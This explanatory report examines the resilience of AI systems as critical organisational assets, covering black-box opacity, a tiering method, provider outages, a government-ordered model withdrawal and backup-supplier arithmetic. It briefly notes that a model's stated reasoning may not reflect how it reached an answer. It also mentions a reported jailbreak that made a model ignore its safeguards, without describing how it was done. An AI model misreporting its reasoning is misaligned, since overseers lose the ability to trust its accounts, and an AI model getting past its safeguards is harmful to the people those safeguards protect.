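# The resilience of AI systems as critical organisational assets, and why black-box models make it hard to assess

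## What do resilience and “black box” mean for an AI system?

Resilience is the ability to keep a service within acceptable limits during a disruption, and to restore and adapt it afterwards. IT departments have planned for it for decades, mostly assuming that people wrote the software they depend on. Many organisations now also depend on learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. About three quarters of the British financial firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024 already used AI. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, cites that survey and notes that AI has since moved from marketing and office work into credit decisions, transaction monitoring and customer service. A learned model is usually a black box, meaning that people can observe its outputs but cannot directly see why it produced them.

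A hypothetical insurer rents a large language model, which is trained on text to predict and produce text. The company that supplies the model is the provider, and the insurer is the user organisation. Customers submit 10,000 claims a day, and the model routes each one to a team for handling. On a normal day it misroutes 2% of them, or 200 claims. The insurer's staff, who have since left, used to do this sorting at five minutes a claim, or about 833 hours of work a day.

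### Resilience and the words near it

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job correctly over a stated period and under stated conditions. The model sends 98 of every 100 ordinary claims to the right team, which is evidence about its reliability. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or conditions differ from the expected ones. After a flood, for instance, the insurer would receive hurriedly written claims about kinds of damage that were rare in the training data, and a robust model would still misroute only about 2% of them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines robustness in much the same way but applies it to the whole AI-enabled system, not just the model. Under that definition, a service with a mediocre model can still be robust if it checks its inputs well.

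Availability is the share of time in which a service responds, whether or not its answers are right. Uptime figures generally use this definition, which is looser than the classic academic one. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for *correct* service and counts any period of incorrect service as an outage. By that definition, a model that answers promptly but sends every claim to the motor team is down, even though its uptime report shows 100%. Silent degradation is the gradual version of this fault, in which the quality of outputs falls while the service goes on responding normally.

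Security protects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised interference. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency NIST that is now under revision, describes how security relates to resilience somewhat inconsistently, calling the two "related but distinct" and then saying that security includes resilience. It is safer for a continuity planner to treat them separately. If the provider withdraws its model next month, the insurer's claims processing will stop even though nobody has attacked the system and the insurer's security is intact.

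Resilience differs from the other properties in assuming that some disruption will get past every defence. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (2025), a paper on wireless networks, argues that people often wrongly equate resilience with reliability or robustness, and that the difference lies in recovery and adaptation under unforeseen events. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, also distinguish resilience from fault tolerance, the older engineering discipline of surviving specified component failures. Fault tolerance usually starts from a list of known failures, whereas a resilient system also has to cope with unlisted ones. It may do so at reduced performance, as long as the reduction stays within bounds.

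A service can therefore be reliable without being resilient. If the insurer's model holds its 98% for two years, but the insurer arranges no second model and trains nobody to sort claims, the first long outage will stop claims handling altogether. A rival with a poor model that breaks down every week has a more resilient service if a practised team can take over within ten minutes. Shelby finds the insurer's position common in regulated firms, which can have an accurate, fair and well-documented system but no rehearsed way to carry on without it. Auditors are also better equipped to examine accuracy than resilience. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) treats "performs correctly" and "fails safely" as separate audits with separate methods, and still labels the resilience part "emerging".

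### How IT departments plan for failure

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) sets out the standard routine, designed for servers, mainframes and telecommunications. Planners start with a business impact analysis. They list the processes that each system supports, estimate how an interruption would affect them, and agree with managers how long each process could stay down. NIST calls this limit the maximum tolerable downtime. In the guide's example, an agency can go without invoice processing for 72 hours, although an outage would affect more than 1,000 staff. It can leave inquiries unanswered for only 36 hours, with more than 500 customer complaints expected. British financial regulators use a broader term, impact tolerance, for the most disruption to a service that an organisation has decided in advance it can accept.

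Planners then set two targets for the technology. The recovery time objective is how soon a service must be restored, and the recovery point objective is how much recent data or work may be lost. The recovery time normally has to be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because staff also need time to clear the work that piles up during an outage. If catching up on invoices took 12 hours, the agency would need its system back within 60 hours, not 72. The recovery point depends on how often the organisation backs up its data. With one backup a night, a failure late in the evening can wipe out nearly a day's work.

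Faster recovery costs more. A cold site, a building with power and network connections but no computers, is cheap to keep but slow to bring into use. A mirrored site duplicates the primary site in every technical respect and copies its data in real time, which gives almost continuous availability at the highest price. NIST advises plotting the cost of downtime and the cost of recovery, and aiming for the point where the two curves cross.

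Most of the remaining terms describe ways to meet the targets. Redundancy means keeping spare components that can take over from failed ones. Failover means switching to an equivalent system, while fallback means continuing in a reduced form with people or simpler software. Monitoring tools check whether a service responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error. Exercises test the plan itself, which matters because plans and backups become unreliable without anyone noticing. NIST tells planners to test backup tapes regularly, including at the alternate site, since a copy that nobody has tried to restore may be unusable when it is needed.

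The routine depends on reading source code, though this is only a small part of it. Once the spare system has taken over, a programmer looks for the fault in the original's code, corrects it, and can roughly predict what else the correction will affect.

### Weights in place of rules

If the insurer had written its own sorting program, the program would contain lines such as "if the policy covers a home and the claim mentions water, send it to the property team." If a claim about a burst pipe went to the wrong team, a programmer could find the line that caused the error, see that it did not cover the word "pipe", and add it.

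A language model contains no such line. It converts the text of the claim into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple units. In simplified form, each unit computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are the weights, b is another number set in training, and f is a fixed function. The last layer produces a score for every possible next piece of text, and the model's answer follows from those scores. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the text that actually came next and condenses the error into a single number, L. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made L smaller:

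new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text until the predictions are good, without anyone writing down a rule about pipes.

The code that does all this can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (2026), fitted the training and running of a small language model into 200 lines of Python, and wrote that "everything else is just efficiency". The same code would produce a model that behaves differently if it were trained on different documents. An auditor could therefore read all 200 lines and understand how the model learns without knowing where it would send the burst pipe. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes what training produces in commercial models, which have billions of weights, as "a dense web of connections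 that no human can easily decipher".

A particular fault is easier to trace in a large conventional program than in a language model, even though nobody understands the whole of either. With a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, a programmer can stop at the instruction that gave the wrong result and understand what it does. Tracing a language model the same way gives only a very long list of multiplications. Model versions are also harder to compare, because nearly every weight may differ between releases, whereas two releases of a program differ in certain lines that somebody changed for a reason.

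Asking the model for its reasons does not reliably solve this problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, contrast language models with expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that followed explicit rules people could inspect. A language model can write out a chain of reasoning before answering, but that text may not reflect the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is correct.

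### Opacity of mechanism, of access and of supply

The philosopher Mario Bunge, quoted in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), used the phrase "black box" in 1963 for an approach that studies only what goes into a system and what comes out, and treats its inner structure as irrelevant. Bunge was describing a choice of method, but the insurer did not choose to treat its model this way. What it can do about the problem depends on who lacks which information about the model. Carlos Zednik stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that opacity depends on the observer. Developers typically have the values of a model's weights, but for many purposes those values are the wrong kind of information.

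Opacity of mechanism means that people can read the model's weights but cannot understand them, and the provider's own engineers understand them little better than an insurer does. Opacity of access affects the user organisation, which sees only inputs and outputs because the model runs on the provider's machines. Opacity of supply is more basic, since the organisation may not know which model is in a product it has bought, or that the product contains one.

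The usual academic scheme divides opacity slightly differently. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. Opacity of access and of supply both come largely from what Burrell calls secrecy, although supply can also be obscure through inattention. Technical illiteracy is a handicap too, but an organisation can overcome it by hiring people with the right skills. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) accordingly distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, to users without the right skills, from systems that are opaque in principle, to everyone.

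A system an organisation buys or rents can have one of these kinds of opacity without another. If the insurer downloaded a model whose developer publishes the weights and ran it on its own servers, it would know exactly which model it had and could inspect every number in it, but the opacity of mechanism would remain. If it instead rented a hand-written rules engine over the internet, it would see only inputs and outputs, but the supplier could explain any decision on request. IT departments have dealt with this opacity of access for as long as they have rented software.

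Opacity of supply can now also easily arise by accident. Shelby describes AI entering a firm inside a vendor's product, or when a delivery team builds it into a workflow, without anyone recording it in the register of systems that the firm's important services depend on. Even a model the firm knows about may change version without notice. This undermines assessment because, as Pan and colleagues point out, test results hold for the exact configuration tested, and a change of model, prompt or tool may invalidate them. An insurer that tested its sorter in March and was not told of a new version in April is relying on evidence about a system it no longer uses.

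Contracts could remove most opacity of supply by requiring the seller to name the model and its version and to give warning before changing either. Such a clause has precedent, since NIST listed change notification in 2010 among the terms to settle when hiring a backup site. However, a seller can disclose only what its own suppliers have disclosed to it, so the clause is less effective when the supply chain is long.

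Contracts can partly address opacity of access. A provider can agree to keep a version fixed for a stated period, hand over logs, and let the customer or an outside auditor run tests. It will seldom hand over the weights of a model it sells, and an ordinary insurer has little leverage to insist. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which the party in power could find out the reasons for a decision but chooses not to share them. Müller's example is a bank and its customer, but a provider that knows what it changed in the latest version and does not tell the insurer is in much the same position as the bank.

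A contract cannot remove opacity of mechanism, because the provider cannot supply an explanation it does not have. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the weights compute, may eventually produce some of that explanation. For now, the insurer can require its provider to report every test it has run on the model and still not learn why the burst pipe claim went to the motor team.

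## When does an AI system become a critical asset?

An AI system is a critical asset if its loss or corruption would stop or seriously harm a service that the organisation must provide. The insurer described above has to pay claims, and it relies solely on a rented model to send each claim to a team that handles that kind of loss. No one can assess a claim until it reaches that team. If the model stopped, or began sending everything to the wrong team, payments would slow and eventually stop. The model is therefore critical, whoever owns it and however it works. British resilience rules also start from the service and, as Shelby notes, make no distinction between a model, a database and a payment network.

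Whether an AI system is a critical asset does not depend on its price. If the provider charged half a penny a claim, the insurer would pay £50 a day for the sorting, and the provider would rank near the bottom of the insurer's suppliers by spending. The same insurer might spend £2 million on a custom model that writes marketing emails, and if that model failed, a campaign would go out a week late.

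Loss and corruption need to be assessed separately, because a system that is easy to do without can still be dangerous when it goes wrong. The insurer could probably manage for a day without a model that screens claims for fraud, since it would still pay claims. If the same model started flagging honest customers as fraudsters, the harm could be serious within hours.

A manager can work all this out by following a claim through the organisation, without understanding how the model works internally. The model's opacity therefore barely hinders this part of a resilience assessment. Undisclosed models in suppliers' products are a bigger obstacle, because nobody can trace a service through a model they do not know is there.

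### How dependence grows unnoticed

An AI system often becomes critical without anyone deciding that it should. A supplier adds an AI feature to software the firm already uses, staff find it helpful, other teams build on it, and eventually the firm retires the process that the feature replaced. Each step may be sensible and too small to prompt a review.

Bought-in AI has spread widely in British finance. Third-party products made up a third of AI use cases in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, up from 17% in 2022, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it, which Finextra attributes in part to this reliance on outside suppliers. The regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*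 (2026), in October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of firms had adopted AI by then. The same survey found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, broadly those that matter most to a firm, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). That figure cannot be compared with the earlier third, which covered all use cases, but it shows that firms rely on outside AI for important work.

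Employees also bring AI in themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, while workers used it for their own tasks in 23% of firms. In some of those firms, workers had started using it without their employer formally adopting it. Business use has also exceeded firms' own forecasts. In late 2026 it was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

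A system can also become more important without any change to its technology. Shelby calls this scope creep. The insurer might introduce a model that summarises long claims to save its assessors reading. A year later, the fraud team reads only the summaries, and the payments software takes the size of the loss from them. A wrong number in a summary now changes what a customer receives.

The final step is the removal of the older process. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies announced and blamed on AI. The count leaves out teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Those teams are a particular worry for a continuity planner because, unlike a layoff, this kind of loss can happen without a decision that someone can review. A firm that loses its experienced sorters one at a time may never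 notice that it has lost its backup.

### What the asset consists of

A register entry that reads "language model, rented" would omit most of what the insurer has to protect. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, recommends an "AI bill of materials", a parts list for each critical workflow. It covers models and their versions, datasets, fine-tunes (adjustments made by further training), software libraries, retrieval sources, tools, and the orchestration software that connects them. Leach, of the industry body the Cloud Security Alliance, also wants firms to keep versions of their prompts and policies and a log of decisions. Test sets and the knowledge of staff belong on the list too, because without them the insurer could not judge a replacement. For the claims sorter, a basic inventory might look like this:

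| Component | What the insurer has | Effect of loss or corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or access rights | A contract and an access key for the provider's model | Sorting stops |
| Data | Past claims, with the team that finally handled each one | The insurer has nothing with which to adapt another model |
| Prompts | Written instructions that name the teams and settle borderline cases | The same model sorts differently |
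| Retrieval sources | A list of current teams and policies that the software adds to each request | Claims go to a team that closed last month |
| Tool permissions | The right to put claims in a queue, but not to pay them | Sorting stops if they are too narrow; an error can move money if they are too wide |
| Test sets | 500 claims with known right answers | Staff cannot check whether a new version sorts as well as the old one |
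| Logs | A record of each claim, the model version and its answer | Staff cannot find the claims that a faulty version misrouted |
| Staff knowledge | People who know how to sort claims and why the borderline rules exist | Nobody can take over, or recognise a plausible wrong answer |

The provider controls the model and can withdraw access to it. The insurer holds nearly everything else, most of which is ordinary files and settings that an IT department already knows how to copy and restore. But the parts have to match. Whoever wrote the prompt tried it out on a particular version of the model, and it may work worse on another, so a backup of the prompt is of limited use without a record of the model version. With a good list of each service's parts, the insurer can also find the services that used a version the provider later reports as defective, and work out which decisions to review.

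### The criticality-substitutability matrix

Shelby's July 2026 paper proposes a way to decide how much protection each system needs. A firm first lists the AI components behind each important service, then rates each one for criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much the component contributes to the service and how much of the service's impact tolerance its failure would use up. Substitutability is how easily the firm could continue the service without the component.

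Criticality is either high or low, but substitutability has three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service could revert to a reduced form, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, and stay within its impact tolerance. It is irreducible if neither is possible, so that losing the component means losing the service. The combinations lead to four tiers:

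| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Low criticality | Tier 4 | Not specified | Tier 3 |

A Tier 1 system needs assurance from its provider, a plan for leaving that provider, and board attention. The firm should also try to make the system easier to replace so that it leaves the tier. For Tier 2, the firm sets an impact tolerance for running without the AI and regularly rehearses this. Tier 3 systems need to be contained and watched, mainly because scope creep could turn them into Tier 1 systems. Tier 4 needs only standard monitoring and change control. Shelby's tier descriptions do not mention a system that is degradable and of low criticality, though Tier 4's light treatment seems to suit it.

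Shelby applies the method to three examples from a financial firm. One is a customer-service assistant built on a language model. Its criticality is high because it handles first-line queries, but it falls in Tier 2 because the firm still has a contact centre that could take over the work. It would move towards Tier 1 if the firm cut the contact centre too far. Another is a learned model that monitors payments for suspicious transactions and has replaced a rules engine. If the firm has scrapped the rules engine and has no equivalent, the model is in Tier 1. Shelby suggests that the firm might maintain a set of rules as a backup.

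The remaining example is a provider whose model runs the assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of documents from new customers. Shelby says that no single use may be critical here, which is hard to reconcile with the assistant's high rating. Even so, an outage at the provider would affect all of these uses at once, and a firm that rated them one by one would miss the combined exposure. The method therefore includes a separate assessment of each provider.

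The hypothetical insurer's claims sorter changes tier when the staff who could do its work leave. Sorting a day's 10,000 claims by hand takes about 111 people working seven and a half hours each. While the insurer employed them, the model was highly critical but degradable, and belonged in Tier 2. Once they have left, only another model could replace the sorter, and the insurer has not arranged one. If the insurer can tolerate a backlog of 20,000 claims, or two days' work, but needs three weeks to set up and check a replacement, the sorter is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. It would return to Tier 2 if the insurer prepared a second model that could take over within a day.

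The move between tiers may also be gradual. With 60 sorters left, the insurer could process 5,400 claims a day during an outage, and the backlog would pass 20,000 on the fifth day. The model would count as degradable for a three-day outage and irreducible for a two-week one, so a rating is of little use unless it specifies the length of the outage. The model's weights and 2% error rate stay the same as the number of sorters falls, so neither testing the model nor understanding how it works would show that the service had become more fragile.

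Shelby acknowledges that the matrix has limits. It is qualitative, Shelby asserts its thresholds instead of deriving them from data, and the examples are stylised. For future work, the paper proposes a numerical score for the time and effort of substitution. It reports no trial in a real firm, so there is no evidence yet that two assessors would put the same system in the same tier, or that firms using the method recover faster.

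Experience in the US government suggests that organisations may struggle to rate AI systems consistently. Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies must label some of these uses "high-impact" and follow minimum risk-management practices for them. FedScoop found substantial variation in how agencies disclosed high-impact uses. Part of this may reflect real differences in their work, but agencies also have a reason to use the label sparingly because it brings extra obligations. A qualitative rating is probably good enough to separate a claims sorter from a tool that tidies up meeting notes, but it is less dependable for the cases in between.

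### If most AI use is not critical

A sceptical manager might reply that most AI use is too minor to need any of this, and the adoption figures largely support that view. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of American establishments used AI in the Census Bureau figures available in early December 2026. That is up from between 17% and 20% in the period from December 2025 to May 2026, as reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was only 40.7% in October, according to a chart of the bureau's data in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

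Individual workers mostly use AI lightly. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In a different survey from May, generative AI accounted for 6.3% of working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Firms' use is similarly limited. In the Census working paper, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist with tasks, and just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

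Other surveys give much higher adoption rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The adoption rate depends heavily on who answers and how researchers count firms. The main Census figure gives every firm equal weight, and weighting firms by employment raised the working paper's figure from 18% to 32%. Yet the executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

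The manager is therefore right that critical uses are a minority. But these surveys mostly measure how many people or firms use AI, and how much, which is a poor guide to what would happen without it. Once the insurer's human sorters have left, no employee uses the claims sorter, so a survey of the remaining staff could record no AI use even though a model handles every claim. A marketing department where everyone drafts emails with a chatbot would raise the figures, but in an outage its staff would write the emails themselves.

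If few uses are critical, it makes sense to find them and spend most of the effort on them. Suppose a firm has 40 AI uses and 400 staff-days a year to protect them, and that preparing and rehearsing a substitute for a critical system takes 80 days. An equal split gives each use ten days, which is too few to finish a substitute for any critical system. If three of the uses are critical, the firm could instead prepare substitutes for all three in 240 days and still have about four days for each of the others.

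Some evidence suggests that reliance on AI is concentrated, so an organisation may be able to find its critical systems by looking first at where AI saves the most time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours that workers said AI saved them. Hours saved are not the same as criticality, but a team that saves a day a week is a sensible place to check whether anyone still does the work without AI.

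A weakness of ranking is that a system missing from the list gets no protection. Leach advises firms to start with their highest-consequence decisions instead of building the largest inventory. This is compatible with Shelby's mapping if the firm begins with a short list of essential services and traces each one through its software and suppliers. Leach also suggests that boards ask whether the service would degrade gracefully or stop if the firm paused its most important agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) tomorrow.

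Whether a system is critical can change within months, so a firm should reassess it whenever the firm gives the model a new permission, lets another team build on its output, or plans to retire the process it replaced. The insurer should have done this before its last sorters left, when it could still have paid some of them to stay.

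## What happens when an AI supplier stops, and can a second model take over?

Once its last claims sorters have left, the hypothetical insurer can route claims only while its provider supplies the model. Supply can stop because the provider's systems break down, because it has to withdraw the model without notice, or because it retires the model on a date announced in advance. Most outages end within hours, but a withdrawal can last for weeks and a retirement is permanent. A second model from another company protects the insurer only if it is still available when the first one stops and can do the same job.

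### Outages

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that an online service is not working. It analysed 3.72 million American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, covering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. The four AI services had a combined 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier.

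The rise is probably smaller than it looks. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days, and it had received almost no reports before mid-July 2025, a period covering about 195 of the 471 days. If those were its quietest days, Claude's median falls among the quietest 15% of the days since then, so ten times the median is a low threshold for a service that was growing fast. More users also send more reports, even if the service fails no more often. The count for the other three services still at least doubled, from at most six disruption days a year earlier to 12 in total.

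nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* points out that user reports do not measure uptime. On 21 July 2026, for example, some people could not log in to ChatGPT during two periods totalling about half an hour. OpenAI (2026) wrote afterwards that the fault had not directly affected its models or its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The insurer's software uses an API, so it would probably have kept sorting claims while users reported problems to Downdetector.

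Two days later a different fault did affect the API, and some customers had errors or delays over nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced it to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service had begun to recover when that provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic disrupted the network again.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, American time, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies Anthropic's status updates, and Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026).

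| Service | Disruption (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 to shortly after 17:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 to 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 to 15:15, from user complaints and outside monitoring | None; Google listed no incident |

Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). It did not name the partners, but Anthropic is a likely one. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a Memphis data centre where SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic has contracted for all the capacity since May. Claude's errors also began within four minutes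 of Grok's. But if Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs somewhere else. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that no vendor linked the incidents.

ChatGPT's trouble started over an hour later. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported that some users suspected people who had lost Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI attributed the trouble to a routing error, which can happen without extra traffic, so its explanation gives that theory little support but does not rule it out.

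The insurer would have coped with this outage. If claims arrive evenly through the day, about 1,250 would build up in three hours, well below the backlog of 20,000 it can tolerate. A service that has to answer while a customer waits would have failed at once. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, argues that three hours of downtime do not justify rebuilding anything, but that firms should ask which of their processes stop and whether the backup runs on separate infrastructure. Older models from the same provider would not have been a dependable backup, since the outage also affected Claude versions going back to Opus 4.6.

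### Withdrawal without notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 widely on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a more capable version for selected customers. Three days later, it received a US government directive about both models in the afternoon and had taken them offline by that night, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily restrict use by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone (Wheatley, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Access returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

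Little is documented about what customers did in those 19 days. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days, so few organisations can have had time to make an important service depend on it. The order covered only the two new models, so a customer whose prompts still worked on an older Claude model could presumably return to it. The effect would have been much worse if the order had covered a model in use for a year.

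Suppose the insurer had moved its sorter to Fable 5 in that first week and kept no way to switch back. Its backlog would have passed 20,000 claims after two days and reached 190,000 by the time access returned. A replacement takes three weeks to set up and check, so it would not have been ready by then. The insurer also could not have known in June whether to start work on a replacement, because Anthropic said only that it hoped to restore access "as soon as possible". If the insurer were British, better identity checks at Anthropic would not have helped, because most of the insurer's staff would be foreign nationals under the order.

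The reported reason for the order was a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Officials gave Anthropic verbal evidence of it. Wheatley cites two possible sources for the government's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute had announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 on its release day, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported a warning from Amazon. The model's opacity therefore affected supply indirectly, because nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that no jailbreak exists. Researchers may find one after customers have started to rely on the model.

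A second supplier would have helped in June, because the order named only one company's models. A broader order could cover several American providers, and an insurer worried about that would want a backup from another country or one it can run on its own machines.

### Planned retirement

Providers retire old models largely because running them takes up chips that newer models could use. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to the model would fail once it was retired. Providers can change such policies, so a customer should check the current one and, for a critical system, write a notice period into the contract.

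Sixty days' notice is more than enough for one service that takes three weeks to move. But if five of the insurer's services use the same model and one small team has to move them one at a time, the work takes 15 weeks, or 105 days. A longer notice period would help, as would an up-to-date list of the services that use each model. When the notice goes to one of the insurer's suppliers, the supplier may not pass it on, and the insurer may learn that a claims-handling product used the retired model only when the product stops working.

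The provider will usually suggest one of its own newer models as the replacement. The insurer then avoids negotiating another contract, but it still has to test the newer model as it would test a competitor's.

### How much downtime a second supplier removes

Suppose a provider is available 99.5% of the time. Its unavailability, q, is 0.005, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the insurer would be without its model for

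8,760 × 0.005 = 43.8 hours a year

If a second provider is equally available and the two fail independently, the fraction of time when both are down is q × q:

8,760 × 0.005² = 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes a year

Common-cause failures, in which one event or shared weakness defeats both suppliers, make the real figure higher. Reliability engineers often estimate them with the beta-factor formula. The symbol β stands for the share of each supplier's downtime that comes from causes that stop both at once, and the fraction of time when both are down becomes

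βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide. If a tenth of downtime has a common cause, the result is 0.0005 + 0.00002, or about 4.6 hours a year.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Time both suppliers are down in a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 2.4 hours |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
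| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

A second supplier is still worth having at β = 10%, because it removes almost nine tenths of the downtime. Adding a third supplier with the same shared causes would save only about 11 more minutes a year. Halving β would save more than two hours a year, so choosing two suppliers that have little in common is better than adding more.

An insurer would mostly have to guess β. On 3 September, a customer with Claude as its main model and ChatGPT as its backup could have had trouble with both for at least 34 minutes, more than twice the 13 minutes expected in a year if the two suppliers failed independently. The two figures are not quite comparable, because 13 minutes is an average over many years. If each supplier's 43.8 hours of downtime a year came in three-hour outages, two independent suppliers would be down together about once in seven years, for an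 hour and a half on average.

Simultaneous outages at three suppliers are harder to attribute to chance. On the same assumptions, they would happen about once in 900 years, or about once in 110 years if each supplier were available only 99% of the time. These figures are rough, since many requests still succeeded during the September outages and the incident attracted attention because it was unusual. Outages may also be more common in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, but that would make the suppliers less independent.

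The switch between suppliers can fail too. Suppose every claim passes through one gateway, a program that forwards requests to whichever model is working. If the gateway is available 99.9% of the time, it adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year, about twice the downtime from the two suppliers' shared outages at β = 10%. Tauschek therefore recommends a redundant gateway for critical work.

This arithmetic would be the same for a rented payroll system. A customer can do it without knowing how the model works, but cannot estimate β without knowing what its suppliers depend on. The calculation also leaves out the hours when a model responds but answers badly.

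### Suppliers that share suppliers

Different AI providers may depend on the same companies. Besides SpaceX, Anthropic relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, according to ITPro. Google also sells its own model, Gemini, so an insurer that chose Gemini as its backup for Claude might depend on Google for both.

Tauschek describes past failures of this kind. In June 2025 a faulty policy update spread through Google Cloud within seconds, and many of its APIs returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that carries and protects internet traffic, lost several services in the same incident because one of its storage systems relied on a supplier that had failed. Four months later a fault in a single region of Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat, which a customer might have thought were unrelated.

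A company lower in the supply chain can also withdraw on purpose. After leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk reserved the right to take the computing capacity back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic's customers share the risk, but an insurer would not find it in its own contracts because it has none with SpaceX.

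Customers' backup plans can become a common cause of failure. Suppose two providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity. If one stops and all its customers switch automatically, the other faces demand equal to 140% of its capacity. Programs that resend every failed request add to the load. Tauschek suggests queues, limits on retries and "circuit breakers", which stop software from calling a service that keeps failing. An insurer can also pay for reserved capacity at its second provider, but it cannot control what other customers do. This is partly why financial regulators have become interested in suppliers that many firms share.

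Cornelißen recommends a model that runs on the organisation's own hardware for independence, and notes that it does not have to be the strongest one available. Claims sorting is a fairly simple task, so a modest model with published weights might be good enough. The insurer could keep using it during a provider's outage or after its developer stopped offering it. But the insurer would have to buy and maintain machines that sit idle most of the year, and keep staff who know how to run them.

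### Why another model is not a spare copy

A mirrored site runs the same program as the primary site and should give the same answers. Customers that rent a model usually cannot keep such a copy because the provider holds the weights, so their second model is normally a different product.

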